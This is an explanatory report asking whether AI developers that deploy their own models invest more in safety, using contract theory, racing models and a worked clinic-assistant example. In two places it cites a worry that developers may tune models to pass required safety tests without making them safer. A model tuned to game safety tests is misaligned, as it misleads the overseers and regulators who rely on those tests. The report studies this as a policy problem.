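# Do AI developers that deploy their own models invest more in safety than those that leave deployment to others?

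## Who trains, who deploys, and what counts as safety investment

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, reaches its users in two stages. First, a company called the developer trains the model by processing a very large amount of text and other data on specialised computer chips. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", that enable it to write, program and answer questions. Then a company called the deployer puts the model to use in a product. A company that owns both stages is an integrated developer. When the stages have different owners, who deal with each other through a contract, a licence or an open release, the arrangement is called separation.

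Firms can make a model less harmful during both training and deployment. Safety investment is the money, staff or computing power a firm commits, or the delay it accepts, to reduce harm from a model. The question is whether common ownership of training and deployment raises or lowers safety investment when the model and its use stay the same.

Holding the model and its use fixed is very hard in practice, though easy in theory. A developer that deploys its own model may train a different one from the model it would have licensed out, or sell to different people, and a homework helper needs different precautions from a tool for chemists, whoever owns it. Comparisons between real companies therefore mix the effect of who deploys the model with the effects of these other differences. It is also somewhat unclear whose investment to count. A developer that leaves deployment to another firm might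 cut its own safety staff while the other firm hires more, so that the developer's investment falls and the total rises. The total matters most to the people who might get hurt, but the developer's share deserves separate attention because only the developer can take some precautions.

In an invented example, a model maker trains a general-purpose model, and a clinic software firm uses it to build an assistant that drafts replies to patients' questions about their medicines. Doctors' offices pay for the assistant. Under separation the two firms have a contract, while under integration the model maker also owns the clinic product. The model and the patients are the same in both cases.

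### From own product to open release

The clearest case of integration is a developer that runs a consumer product on its own models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and its GPT models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, treats developer and deployer as roles rather than kinds of company, since one firm can fill several. Google, for example, rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in its Gemini app.

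A developer can also sell access to its model through an interface, which lets the deployer's software send requests over the internet and get answers back. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Notion, a workplace software company that built a feature on Anthropic's Claude models this way. A third company is involved when a cloud provider hosts the model. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can use Claude through its Bedrock service. AWS bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

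Exclusive licences matter less than they used to. Microsoft held the best-known one, for OpenAI's technology. In April 2026 the two companies made it non-exclusive, though it runs through 2032, The Next Web reported. A day later, Amazon announced that it would sell OpenAI's models too, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). Some narrower exclusive deals remain. OpenAI (2026) made AWS the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. SoftBank Group (2025) expected its joint venture with OpenAI to be the only seller in Japan of Crystal intelligence, a business package. Both deals cover a product built around the models, and the models themselves are still sold elsewhere.

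The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and others download and run the model. Alibaba's Qwen models are a current example. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, with no customer involved. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as putting "closing the loop" at the core of its business plan, which means using AI systems to improve AI systems. A model used this way can matter a great deal before anyone outside the company has used it.

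Most large developers combine several of these. Anthropic runs its own apps and sells access both directly and through three clouds. The cloud channel brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026); most of the rest came from customers who pay by use. Anthropic says it uses the clouds to reach customers through sales networks that would be hard for any single firm to copy. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed and publishes the weights of others. Alibaba gives Qwen away and also charges for hosting it. Meta released its Llama models as open weights through 2025, then in 2026 offered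 Muse Spark only through its own apps and an interface.

Integration is a matter of degree, and ownership can be partial too. Amazon, which resells Claude, also holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic. Revenue shares roughly indicate how integrated one company is, but they do not compare well across companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) points out that Anthropic books the full value of sales through its cloud partners and treats their cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain sales.

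### Safety work in training and in deployment

A developer does some safety work before anyone uses its model. It chooses the training data and can leave out dangerous material. It also does alignment training, which pushes the model towards honest and harmless behaviour, and tests the result before release by trying to provoke bad behaviour. A deployer that only buys access can and should test the finished model in its own product, but it can change what the model has learned only through whatever customisation the developer offers. A deployer of an open-weight model can retrain it, which may make it more or less safe.

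The remaining work happens while people are using the model. It consists of filtering requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, limiting who gets access, and responding to incidents. How much of this each party can do depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can filter and monitor use | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Developer | Developer |
| Paid access through an interface | Developer on its servers, deployer inside its product | Either |
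| Hosting by a cloud partner | Host and deployer, plus the developer as far as the contracts allow | Host, on its own account or at the developer's request |
| Exclusive licence | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |
| Open-weight release | Whoever runs the copy | Only whoever runs the copy |
| Internal deployment | Developer | Developer |

Neither stage can replace the other. A weakness in the underlying model can pass into every application that uses it, so a repair by the developer reaches many products at once. The clinic software firm knows that its users are patients and what they usually ask. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a similar case, in which a user relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medicine, the deployer could have added warnings or filters, the platform that carried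 the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They think reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions would have been cheapest or most effective. They also warn that firms further down the chain may lack the resources or the incentive to monitor use well.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, illustrates how much deployment-stage work another company can do while the developer still owns the model. Anthropic required that users' prompts and the model's responses be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then deletes it will miss the pattern. The rule applies wherever the model is sold, including on other companies' clouds, according to Anthropic's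 *Covered Models*. On Amazon Bedrock, however, AWS does this work. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and may have people review it, because Anthropic makes this a condition of access, and that Anthropic does not receive the content. AWS may also run its own automated classifiers on the use of other firms' models and can suspend customers who will not comply with the rules, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

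Then in September Anthropic announced another version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for customers who could not accept an outside company holding their data. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems scan them and the customer's staff investigate what they flag. For a regulated firm, the alert queue "is now yours to staff", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Three different parties can therefore hold and review the records of a single model. Because the same company trains the model each time, who monitors it depends largely on contracts and not on ownership alone.

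Developers have less control over a model once its weights are public. InfoQ (2026) reported that on June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and the related restricted model Mythos 5, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned to general sale. Alibaba could not revoke access in this way to copies of Qwen already on other people's machines.

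### Who gets hurt, and who pays

A firm's reasons to invest in a safeguard depend on whom it protects. Suppose the clinic assistant keeps getting doses wrong and staff catch the errors. The doctors' office, which pays for the assistant, loses hours to corrections and cancels, so the clinic software firm loses revenue within months. If a newspaper reports the errors, the firm's reputation also suffers, and offices that never had a problem stop buying. The model maker may avoid this reputational damage if few people know the assistant uses its model, but an integrated developer can't because its own name is on the product.

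Unlike customers, outsiders who are harmed may not be able to respond by taking their business elsewhere. A patient who follows a wrong dose did not choose the software and probably has not heard of it. A thief might also steal a clinic's login and use the model to attack a foreign hospital that buys from neither firm. Anthropic says it has seen misuse through stolen business credentials. Reputational damage can turn some of this harm into a loss for the firms, but only if the public can trace the harm, and long supply chains make that difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists dispersed responsibility among the harms of AI supply chains.

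Customers sometimes penalise a measure that protects outsiders. The day after Fable 5 came out, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model because of the storage rule, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which relied on reporting by The Verge. Anthropic later listed the rule as a risk to its business, and OpenAI announced an option without storage in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced the customer-held version. Many customers have their own confidentiality duties to others, so it would be unfair to read their response as indifference to safety.

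When a firm's choice harms someone else, economists call that harm an externality. Merging two firms gives their owner a financial reason to count the harm they do to each other, but not the harm they do to everyone else. Suppose a dose-checking filter costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm: $0.5 million to the clinic software firm through cancelled contracts, $0.7 million to the model maker through lost business elsewhere, and $1.8 million to patients. The clinic software firm on its own would not buy the filter, because it would save only $0.5 million. A single owner of both businesses would save $1.2 million, so it would buy the filter. But if the model maker's loss were only $0.3 million, the single owner would save $0.8 million and decline as well, however large the patients' losses.

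The firms need not merge to fund the filter. The model maker could pay the clinic software firm $0.6 million towards it, and both would come out ahead. This works for a filter that either side can check, but it works badly for anything like careful attention. If the model maker pays for staff to read alerts, it may have no way to tell whether they read them or click them away. This is moral hazard, the weakening of effort when others cannot observe it or when others bear the harm from its absence. The same problem applies to the model maker's alignment training, which the clinic software firm cannot watch. Customer-held monitoring has some of the same problem. Anthropic gets an alert when its scan finds a problem but cannot open the data behind it, Engadget reports, so it would struggle to judge how well the customer followed up. A bank has strong reasons of its own to investigate a stolen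 login, but weaker ones to investigate an employee whose misuse would hurt only strangers.

Every contract about a fast-changing technology is also incomplete to some extent. It cannot specify every relevant action, so ownership and later bargaining decide what happens in the cases it leaves out. For example, Anthropic introduced the storage rule with a new model, when it already had relationships with customers, and accepting the rule would have meant reworking contracts and notifying clients. Anthropic could set this condition because it controlled the model. Its customers could comply, stay with older models or bargain, and more than 100 of them helped design the alternative.

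Finally, limited liability caps what a firm can be made to pay for harm, usually at the value of what it owns. Suppose the clinic assistant has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs patients $50 million, an expected harm of $1 million a year. If the clinic software firm has $5 million in assets, it can lose at most that much, so its expected liability is $100,000 a year. On liability grounds alone, it would pay no more than $100,000 a year for a safeguard that prevents $1 million a year in expected harm. Curl and Rozenshtein make the general point that liability deters less when the defendant cannot cover the damage. A richer owner would have more to lose, though how much it would owe depends on the legal duties of developers and deployers.

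### Why safety budgets are a poor measure

Comparing what integrated and separate firms spend on safety can be misleading, because customers may bear some of the costs. Anthropic charges nothing for the customer-held monitoring scheme, but the customer pays for the cloud storage and the reviewers. The developer's accounts leave out that part of the effort, so someone comparing two developers might mistake a different division of labour for a different level of care.

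More spending on safety does not necessarily mean less risk. Anthropic reserves its extra safeguards for models whose abilities create elevated risk, so high spending may be a sign that a model is dangerous. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that developers will learn to tune models to pass required tests without making them safer, and the cost of that tuning would look like any other safety expense.

Firms also define "safety" differently. One company counts work that makes the clinic assistant more accurate about doses as product quality, while another counts it as safety, and protection against stolen logins may fall under a security budget. Delaying a release can be the most expensive precaution, but it has no budget line. Published measures of developers' safety effort avoid some of these problems by looking at practices rather than spending. For the clinic assistant, the most useful measure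 would be how many wrong doses reach patients when one firm both trains and deploys the model, compared with when two firms divide those roles, but neither firm's accounts contain that figure.

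## Incentive-contract theory: one firm for both stages, or two

A government that wants a new prison can hire one contractor to build it and another to run it, or hire a single contractor for both. Economists have studied how this choice affects what contractors do beyond the terms of their contracts. Their reasoning also applies to AI, with some adjustments, if we treat training as construction and deployment as operation.

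### A builder who will also run the building

Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, imagined a prison builder who could spend extra money in two ways. The builder could make the prison airier and better laid out, which is good for the people in it and makes it cheaper to run. Or the builder could look for savings that the wording of the contract allows but the government did not intend. Hart's example is an electric fence that makes escapes less likely, so that the operator can hire fewer guards.

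In his notation, i is spending on the better building and e is spending on the corner-cutting. The benefit to society is B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e), and the cost of running the prison is C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e). Spending on i raises the benefit and lowers the cost, while spending on e lowers both. He assumes that the savings from e, minus the value of the lost quality, never exceed the amount spent on e, so the ideal amount of e is zero.

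A builder who only builds receives a fixed price and gains nothing from either kind of spending, so it spends nothing on either. A builder who will also run the prison keeps the savings in running costs, so it spends on each until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of running costs, or γ′(i) = 1 and c′(e) = 1. This leads to a better building but also more corner-cutting. The building is still not as good as it should be, because the builder ignores the benefits to inmates and the public.

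Suppose the model maker in the clinic example could spend $3 million on training its model to flag the questions it is unsure about. The clinic software firm employs pharmacists to check replies, and good flags would save it $5 million by showing them which replies need checking. Suppose also that no contract can specify how well a model should recognise its own uncertainty. A separate model maker would pay the $3 million and get nothing back, so it would not do the training. An integrated firm would, because it would get the $5 million saving. But the integrated firm would also spend another $1 million training the model to sound certain, so that doctors' offices query fewer replies. That would save the firm $4 million on pharmacists, but wrong doses would cost patients $6 million.

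| Training choice ($ million) | Cost in training | Saving in deployment | Harm to patients | Gain to an integrated firm | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag uncertain answers | 3 | 5 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Sound certain | 1 | 4 | 6 | +3 | −3 |

On these figures, integration brings both changes and leaves everyone $1 million worse off in total. It would instead produce a net gain of $1 million if the shortcut did $4 million of harm to patients rather than $6 million, or $2 million if a regulator could detect and ban the shortcut. If the two firms could write the flagging into their contract, for example as a pass mark on an agreed test, the clinic software firm could pay the model maker $4 million for it and both would gain. Integration makes a difference only for the parts of training that the firms cannot write into a contract.

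Hart concluded that a government should hire a single contractor when it can specify or measure the service but not the building, and two contractors when it can specify the building but not the service. He speculated that this favours one contractor for hospitals and two for prisons and schools. For the clinic assistant, an auditor could count the wrong doses in a monthly sample of replies, and a penalty based on that count would discourage the shortcut. This favours integration. If a thief steals a model and uses it to harm strangers, nobody has a comparable count, or a good specification of a safe model to put in a contract. The argument therefore gives no clear answer in the theft case, where most of the harm falls on outsiders.

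The prison builder sells once, at a price agreed beforehand, whereas a model maker sells month after month to many deployers, who can try the product first. If better flags cut the clinic software firm's checking costs, the firm will probably notice and may pay more for the model. A separate model maker therefore has some reason to invest, so a prediction of zero investment is too low for AI. Hart considered tying the builder's pay to the later price of operating the prison, but pointed out that the parties might be unable to verify that price. He also left out the operator's own choices, but an AI deployer can cut corners by dismissing the pharmacists, whoever trained the model.

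The model also leaves out sales. The government pays the builder the same amount however pleasant the prison is, whereas a developer with its own app earns more when users like it. This gives an integrated developer a further reason to please users, but not to protect outsiders.

The builder in this model has the same incentives if someone else runs the prison, provided that the builder pays the cost of running it. By the same reasoning, a developer that promised to cover its customers' checking costs would have the same incentives as one that owned the product, including the incentive to make the model sound certain.

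### When failed training makes monitoring more expensive

In Hart's model, spending always has its intended effect. In *Allocating control in agency problems with limited liability and sequential hidden actions*, Schmitz (2005) studies contractors whose work may fail, whose effort nobody can observe, and who have no money of their own to lose. Unlike Hart, he lets the contract cover every outcome the parties can verify.

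Someone who cannot fine a contractor can only offer a bonus for success. Suppose hard work costs the contractor c and raises the chance of success from q to r. The contractor will work hard only if the bonus is at least c/(r − q). Even the smallest such bonus leaves a hard-working contractor with an average of qc/(r − q) after subtracting the cost of the work, because a lazy contractor would still collect the bonus with probability q. Economists call this surplus a rent. It is larger when hard work raises the chance of success by less, because the payer must then offer a bigger bonus.

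To see how this affects two successive stages, suppose a health ministry pays for the clinic assistant and wants a clean year, meaning one without a serious dosing error. This example applies Schmitz's formulas to invented numbers. Hard work on training costs $0.2 million and succeeds half the time, while lazy training always fails. Without careful monitoring, the chance of a clean year is 40% whether or not training succeeded. Careful monitoring costs $1 million and raises that chance to 90% if training succeeded, but only to 60% if it failed. The ministry can see whether training succeeded and whether the year was clean.

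To get careful monitoring, the ministry must offer $2 million for a clean year after successful training and $5 million after failed training. The monitor's rent is then $0.8 million if training succeeded and $2 million if it failed. With two firms, the trainer gets its own bonus of $0.4 million for success and doesn't receive the monitor's rent, so the difference in rent gives it no reason to neglect training. A single firm would earn the larger rent if training failed, so it does have a reason to neglect training. The ministry can prevent this only by raising the bonus for a clean year after successful training to about $3.8 million. The ministry expects to pay $3.2 million in total with one firm and $2.6 million with two.

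The ministry could instead pay for monitoring only when training has succeeded. A single firm would then train carefully without a training bonus, because it earns the monitoring rent only if training succeeds. The expected bill falls to $0.9 million with one firm, compared with $1.1 million with two. But the chance of a clean year is 65%, compared with 75% if the ministry paid for monitoring in every case.

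The ministry does best with two firms and monitoring in every case if a clean year is worth more than $17 million, and with one firm and monitoring only after successful training if it is worth less. Schmitz's assumptions also require a value of at least $3.6 million in this example. The general cut-off is [c₁/(1 − p) + r₀c₂/(r₀ − q)]/(r₀ − q), where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of hard work in training and monitoring, p is the chance that training succeeds, and r₀ is the chance of a clean year with careful monitoring after failed training.

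Usually, though, a ministry can't choose whether the industry has one firm or two. The same formulas give the amount of monitoring it would buy under each arrangement. With two firms, monitoring in every case is worth paying for once a clean year is worth $15 million. With one firm, the threshold is $23 million. Between those values, two firms do more monitoring than one firm would, and outside that range the amount is the same.

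A developer might monitor its own model at lower cost than an outside firm could, because it knows the model. In the example, this advantage is enough to make integration the better choice once the outside firm's monitoring costs are at least 25% higher. Schmitz also considered a payer who sees the result of the first stage before choosing a firm for the second. The payer then keeps the same firm after a success and, if the stakes are high enough, switches to another after a failure. Two separate firms could also collude, with the monitor bribing the trainer to fail. Schmitz found that separation is still better at high stakes if part of every bribe is lost in the transfer.

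The extreme harm that a powerful model could cause seems to favour separate firms, but the payer has to be able to verify that training succeeded. Curl and Rozenshtein's worry that developers will tune models to pass tests applies here, because a trainer could then collect its bonus for an unsafe model. Someone must also be willing to pay to avoid the harm. Customers pay for a useful product, and a year without an accident is worth less to them than to everyone the model might hurt. If customers have little at stake themselves, one firm with less monitoring is cheaper for them. Many real developers also have a great deal to lose, unlike the contractors in the theory, and a merger pools the assets that a court could reach.

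Schmitz remarks that his logic applies equally to employees of one firm and to managers of different firms. An integrated developer could therefore reward its training staff and its monitoring staff separately. This would help the developer's executives, but the ministry would still face one contractor that collects both rents.

### Measured revenue and unmeasured safety

The ministry in that example can at least tell a clean year from a bad one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They began with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

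In the simplest version of the model, the worker has limited attention and does not care which task it goes to. Any reward for the measured task then draws all the attention to that task. If the job is worthless when the unmeasured task gets no attention, the employer's best option is a fixed wage, even if the other task can be measured well. The paper uses this to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely penalise lateness. The homeowner can easily check the completion date but not the attention to detail, and a builder in a hurry will save time on the details.

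The result depends on the tasks competing with each other. If work on one task makes the other easier, a stronger reward for the measured task increases effort on both.

An AI lab fits this description in some ways. It knows its revenue exactly, but nobody knows how many attacks on outsiders its filters have prevented. Its engineers and chips are scarce in the short run, so work on one project delays another. In other ways it fits poorly. An assistant that gives fewer wrong drug doses keeps more customers, so revenue indirectly rewards this safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more closely may make it both more useful and less harmful. And unlike a teacher with a fixed number of hours, a growing lab can hire more people. The theory best fits precautions that protect only outsiders and annoy customers, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable 5.

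In this theory, how a developer is paid matters more than whether it owns the deployment stage. A developer that licenses its model for a flat annual fee is like a worker on a fixed wage. It earns nothing from extra use, so it has no financial incentive to move staff from safety to increasing use. A developer that charges by use, or sells its own product, earns more from every extra sale. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, so a developer that leaves the final product to another firm may have just as strong an incentive to increase sales.

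But a flat fee alone would not produce safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any reward and will divide it as the employer asks. For a lab, this means that its managers care about safety for their own reasons, or at least don't mind working on it. Managers who cared only about money would respond to a flat fee by doing as little work of any kind as possible.

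In the model, the right reward for sales also depends on who owns the assets. Suppose the unmeasured task is to look after an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. An employee does not own the asset and will run it down if sales bring a large bonus, so the employer should keep the bonus small. An independent contractor owns the asset and has reason to protect it, so a strong reward for sales is safe and even necessary. Fast-food chains follow this pattern. Franchisees pay at most 10% of sales as royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay.

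In AI the asset would be a reputation for safety, and a developer that deploys its own models has more of it to lose than one that charges by use for models sold under another firm's brand. This favours integration, but only for harms that the public can trace to the product.

Some evidence supports this theory, though none of it comes from AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies finding that electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and independent agents elsewhere. In the model, in-house staff help because their employer can keep their bonuses small. A developer that buys its deployer can also reduce the bonuses of the deployer's staff, but the merged company as a whole still depends on sales for its income. The difficulty of measuring safety may therefore not by itself be a reason for AI firms to integrate.

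They also advise employers to put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak rewards. A lab could do this by making its safety staff's pay independent of revenue. Two firms could achieve something similar if one handled sales and the other trained the model for a flat fee. However, they concede that a factory may be unable to separate speed from quality, because the same worker produces both. Training has the same difficulty, because one process shapes both what a model can do and how it behaves.

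Where rewards work badly, an employer can also forbid competing activities, such as personal phone calls at work. A similar rule for an AI lab would limit how much of its computing power it could use for anything other than safety.

### One pool of computing power

A lab can use the same chips to serve customers, build stronger AI models or study how to make them safer. Anthropic's share-sale filing describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and adds that demand has historically exceeded supply. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes both statements and models how a regulator should divide such a pool. A companion model, discussed below, has several labs race each other. Neither model compares ownership structures. In both, each lab trains its own AI models and serves customers, and it makes no difference whether those customers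 are members of the public or firms with products of their own.

The scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and there is a 75% chance that people lose control of AI for good. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as assumptions, not estimates. A second version lowers the chance of losing control to 25%. The lab initially puts 50% of its computing power into research on stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. For comparison, Anthropic reported that it used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026.

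The regulator wants more safety research and can take the computing power for it from serving customers or from research on stronger models. Taking it from customers immediately reduces their service. Taking it from research on stronger models delays those models, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. But the delay also exposes people for longer to the dangers of existing models and makes customers wait longer for better ones. The regulator may take away no more than 11.5% of the value of the service customers would have had during the 18 months, and may delay no milestone by more than a year.

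Whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from research on stronger models depends on how much customers can use once the research is finished. If they can then use more than 63.5% of the lab's computing power, finishing early is valuable to them, and the extra safety research should come out of their share. Below that level, it should come out of research on stronger models. When it comes out of the customers' share, spending a steady 15% or so of the lab's computing power on safety cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third and tapering off cuts it to 51%. In the version where the risk starts at 25%, the tapering plan cuts it to 14%.

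The reduction in risk depends on the assumed productivity of safety research, and the choice of where to take its computing power from depends on other assumptions too. If research on stronger models already uses more than 64% of computing power, the computing power for safety should come from that research regardless. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. The threshold also depends on how quickly customers tire of extra service. It falls to 43% under one assumption and rises above 100% under another, so that the computing power should always come from research on stronger models.

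The lab in this model has no aims of its own and does what the regulator orders. A real lab that earned its revenue from customers would lose some of it whenever the regulator diverted computing power from them to safety, so it would have reason to resist even when diverting is the best plan. A developer that publishes its weights and leaves all hosting to others would not lose sales this way. But it would have no customer computing power to divert, so it would have to take chips for safety from its research budget or buy more.

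Gan also assumes that, at the starting shares, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Gan's example is what a lab learns by studying its deployed models. If this is right, deployment produces some safety knowledge as a by-product. A developer that cannot see how people use its model would miss some of that knowledge unless its deployers shared what they learned.

### Racing past a safety quota

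Labs do have aims in the companion model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Each of the three labs chooses how much of its computing power to put into building stronger models. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Each lab wants to arrive early and to win a prize for commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's final value. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all three.

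Slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely, but each lab counts only its own losses. It will delay another month only if doing so lowers the accumulated hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, this threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from competition for the prize. If the labs could set a common speed, the threshold would be r, or 0.25% a month.

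In Gan's model, the racing labs put 50% of their computing power into stronger models, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. The 50% figure is an input, not a prediction, because Gan chose κ to make racing labs settle on it.

The model then requires every lab to do more safety research. The customer column below is what remains after safety and research.

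| Required safety share | Research on stronger models | Left for customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 0% | 53.6% |

The more labs know about safety, the less danger they can remove by delaying, so they speed up. Requiring more safety research still lowers the risk, but by less than it would if the labs kept their original speed. When Gan instead made safety research more productive, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the improvement in most of the cases tested. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 would have the same problem, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

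At a 25% safety requirement, these labs serve no customers. The model leaves out revenue from customers, so the labs lose nothing by cutting them off. A lab that depended on deployment revenue would lose its income, which would give it a reason to race less hard after a safety requirement than the labs in the table.

But leaving out deployment revenue also makes the model understate the cost of safety research. Gan notes that if these labs could choose their own safety share, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. Once customers pay, a lab loses sales with every chip it moves to safety. Deployment revenue therefore raises a lab's cost of both racing and safety research, and the model cannot show which effect is larger. Gan lists the missing revenue among the model's limits.

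The prize also matters more when the technology is more dangerous. With a 75% risk at full speed, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common speed limit, averaged over two methods of calculation. With a 25% risk, it accounts for 44%, and most of the rest comes from each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, can reproduce the 50% research share.

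### What deploying first is worth

Gan treats the prize as a lump sum for whichever lab comes to lead the market. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) examine where such a prize comes from. A firm that deploys early collects user data it can use to improve its model, and its customers find it costly to switch later. In their model, a firm can deploy now or test for one period first. If it deploys an unsafe system, society suffers harm D, and the firm pays L of it. If the system is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain a further C.

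A single firm with no rivals releases at the right time when L = D/(1 + C), where L is the amount the firm pays for harm, D is the total harm, and C is the consumers' gain divided by the firm's. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm, it should pay for a third of the harm. The firm ignores the consumers' gain as well as the harm it doesn't pay for, so making it pay for all the harm would leave it too cautious.

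With two firms, setting liability correctly is no longer enough, because each may release early to avoid losing the market to the other, even when both would earn more by waiting. This is more likely when the firm that releases early keeps a larger share of the market and when the two systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. Firms may also do the opposite and hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) models a similar contest, but in it competing firms always release sooner than is best for society.

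Neither of these models includes a developer that leaves deployment to someone else, but they suggest that how much such a developer gains from being first would matter. It gains less if the deployer keeps the users' data and the relationship with the customer. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, Anthropic does not receive the content that AWS stores. But a developer that charges by use still gains customers by arriving early, so separating development from deployment would probably reduce the gain from being first without eliminating it.

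Deployment also brings in money that a lab can spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to spend on both. On that reasoning, deployment revenue could make labs safer in an industry with few developers and more dangerous in a crowded one.

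## Vertical-integration theory: ownership, bargaining and independent checks

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) explain owning an asset as holding all the rights over it that a contract has not given away, including those nobody thought of when signing. In their example, a publisher contracts with a separate printer for a certain number of copies, and the book sells better than anyone expected. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

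On this view, a merger between a developer and a deployer changes who makes the decisions that their contract left open. Those decisions affect how the two sides later divide their profits, and so how much each invests at the start. This argument depends on which side has more bargaining power, whereas the bundling argument in the previous section depended on who bears the running costs.

### What each side gets back from its investment

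Suppose the clinic software firm could build guardrails (rules and tests that catch wrong doses) around the model maker's current model. The guardrails would be worth $5 million to the firm if the model maker kept that version running for years, but only $1 million if it retired the version soon. The contract does not cover retirement, so once the guardrails exist, the model maker can threaten to retire the version unless the firm gives it a share of the benefit.

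Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides always reach a deal and split the gain from it equally. The clinic software firm therefore expects the $1 million it can count on anyway plus half of the other $4 million, for a total of $3 million. If the guardrails cost $3.5 million, the firm will not build them, even though they are worth more than that. Economists call this hold-up: a firm invests too little because it expects its partner to take part of the return in bargaining.

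The model maker has a similar problem. Training its model more thoroughly on medicines would bring in $5 million from other customers if the clinic software firm shares its pharmacists' corrections, and $1 million if the firm does not. The model maker too expects to keep $3 million.

If the model maker buys the clinic software firm, it controls the corrections and keeps the whole $5 million from its own project. The clinic team becomes a division whose manager, in the theory, still cares only about that division's benefits. But the team no longer controls its own guardrails and would get nothing without a deal, so it can expect only half of the $5 million. If the clinic software firm buys the model maker instead, the outcomes are reversed.

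| Ownership | Clinic team's return on guardrails ($ million) | Model team's return on medical training ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model maker owns both | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Clinic software firm owns both | 5.0 | 2.5 |

If each project costs $2.8 million, separate owners will carry out both, but a merged company will carry out only the buyer's. If each costs $3.5 million, separate owners will carry out neither, but a merged company will still carry out one.

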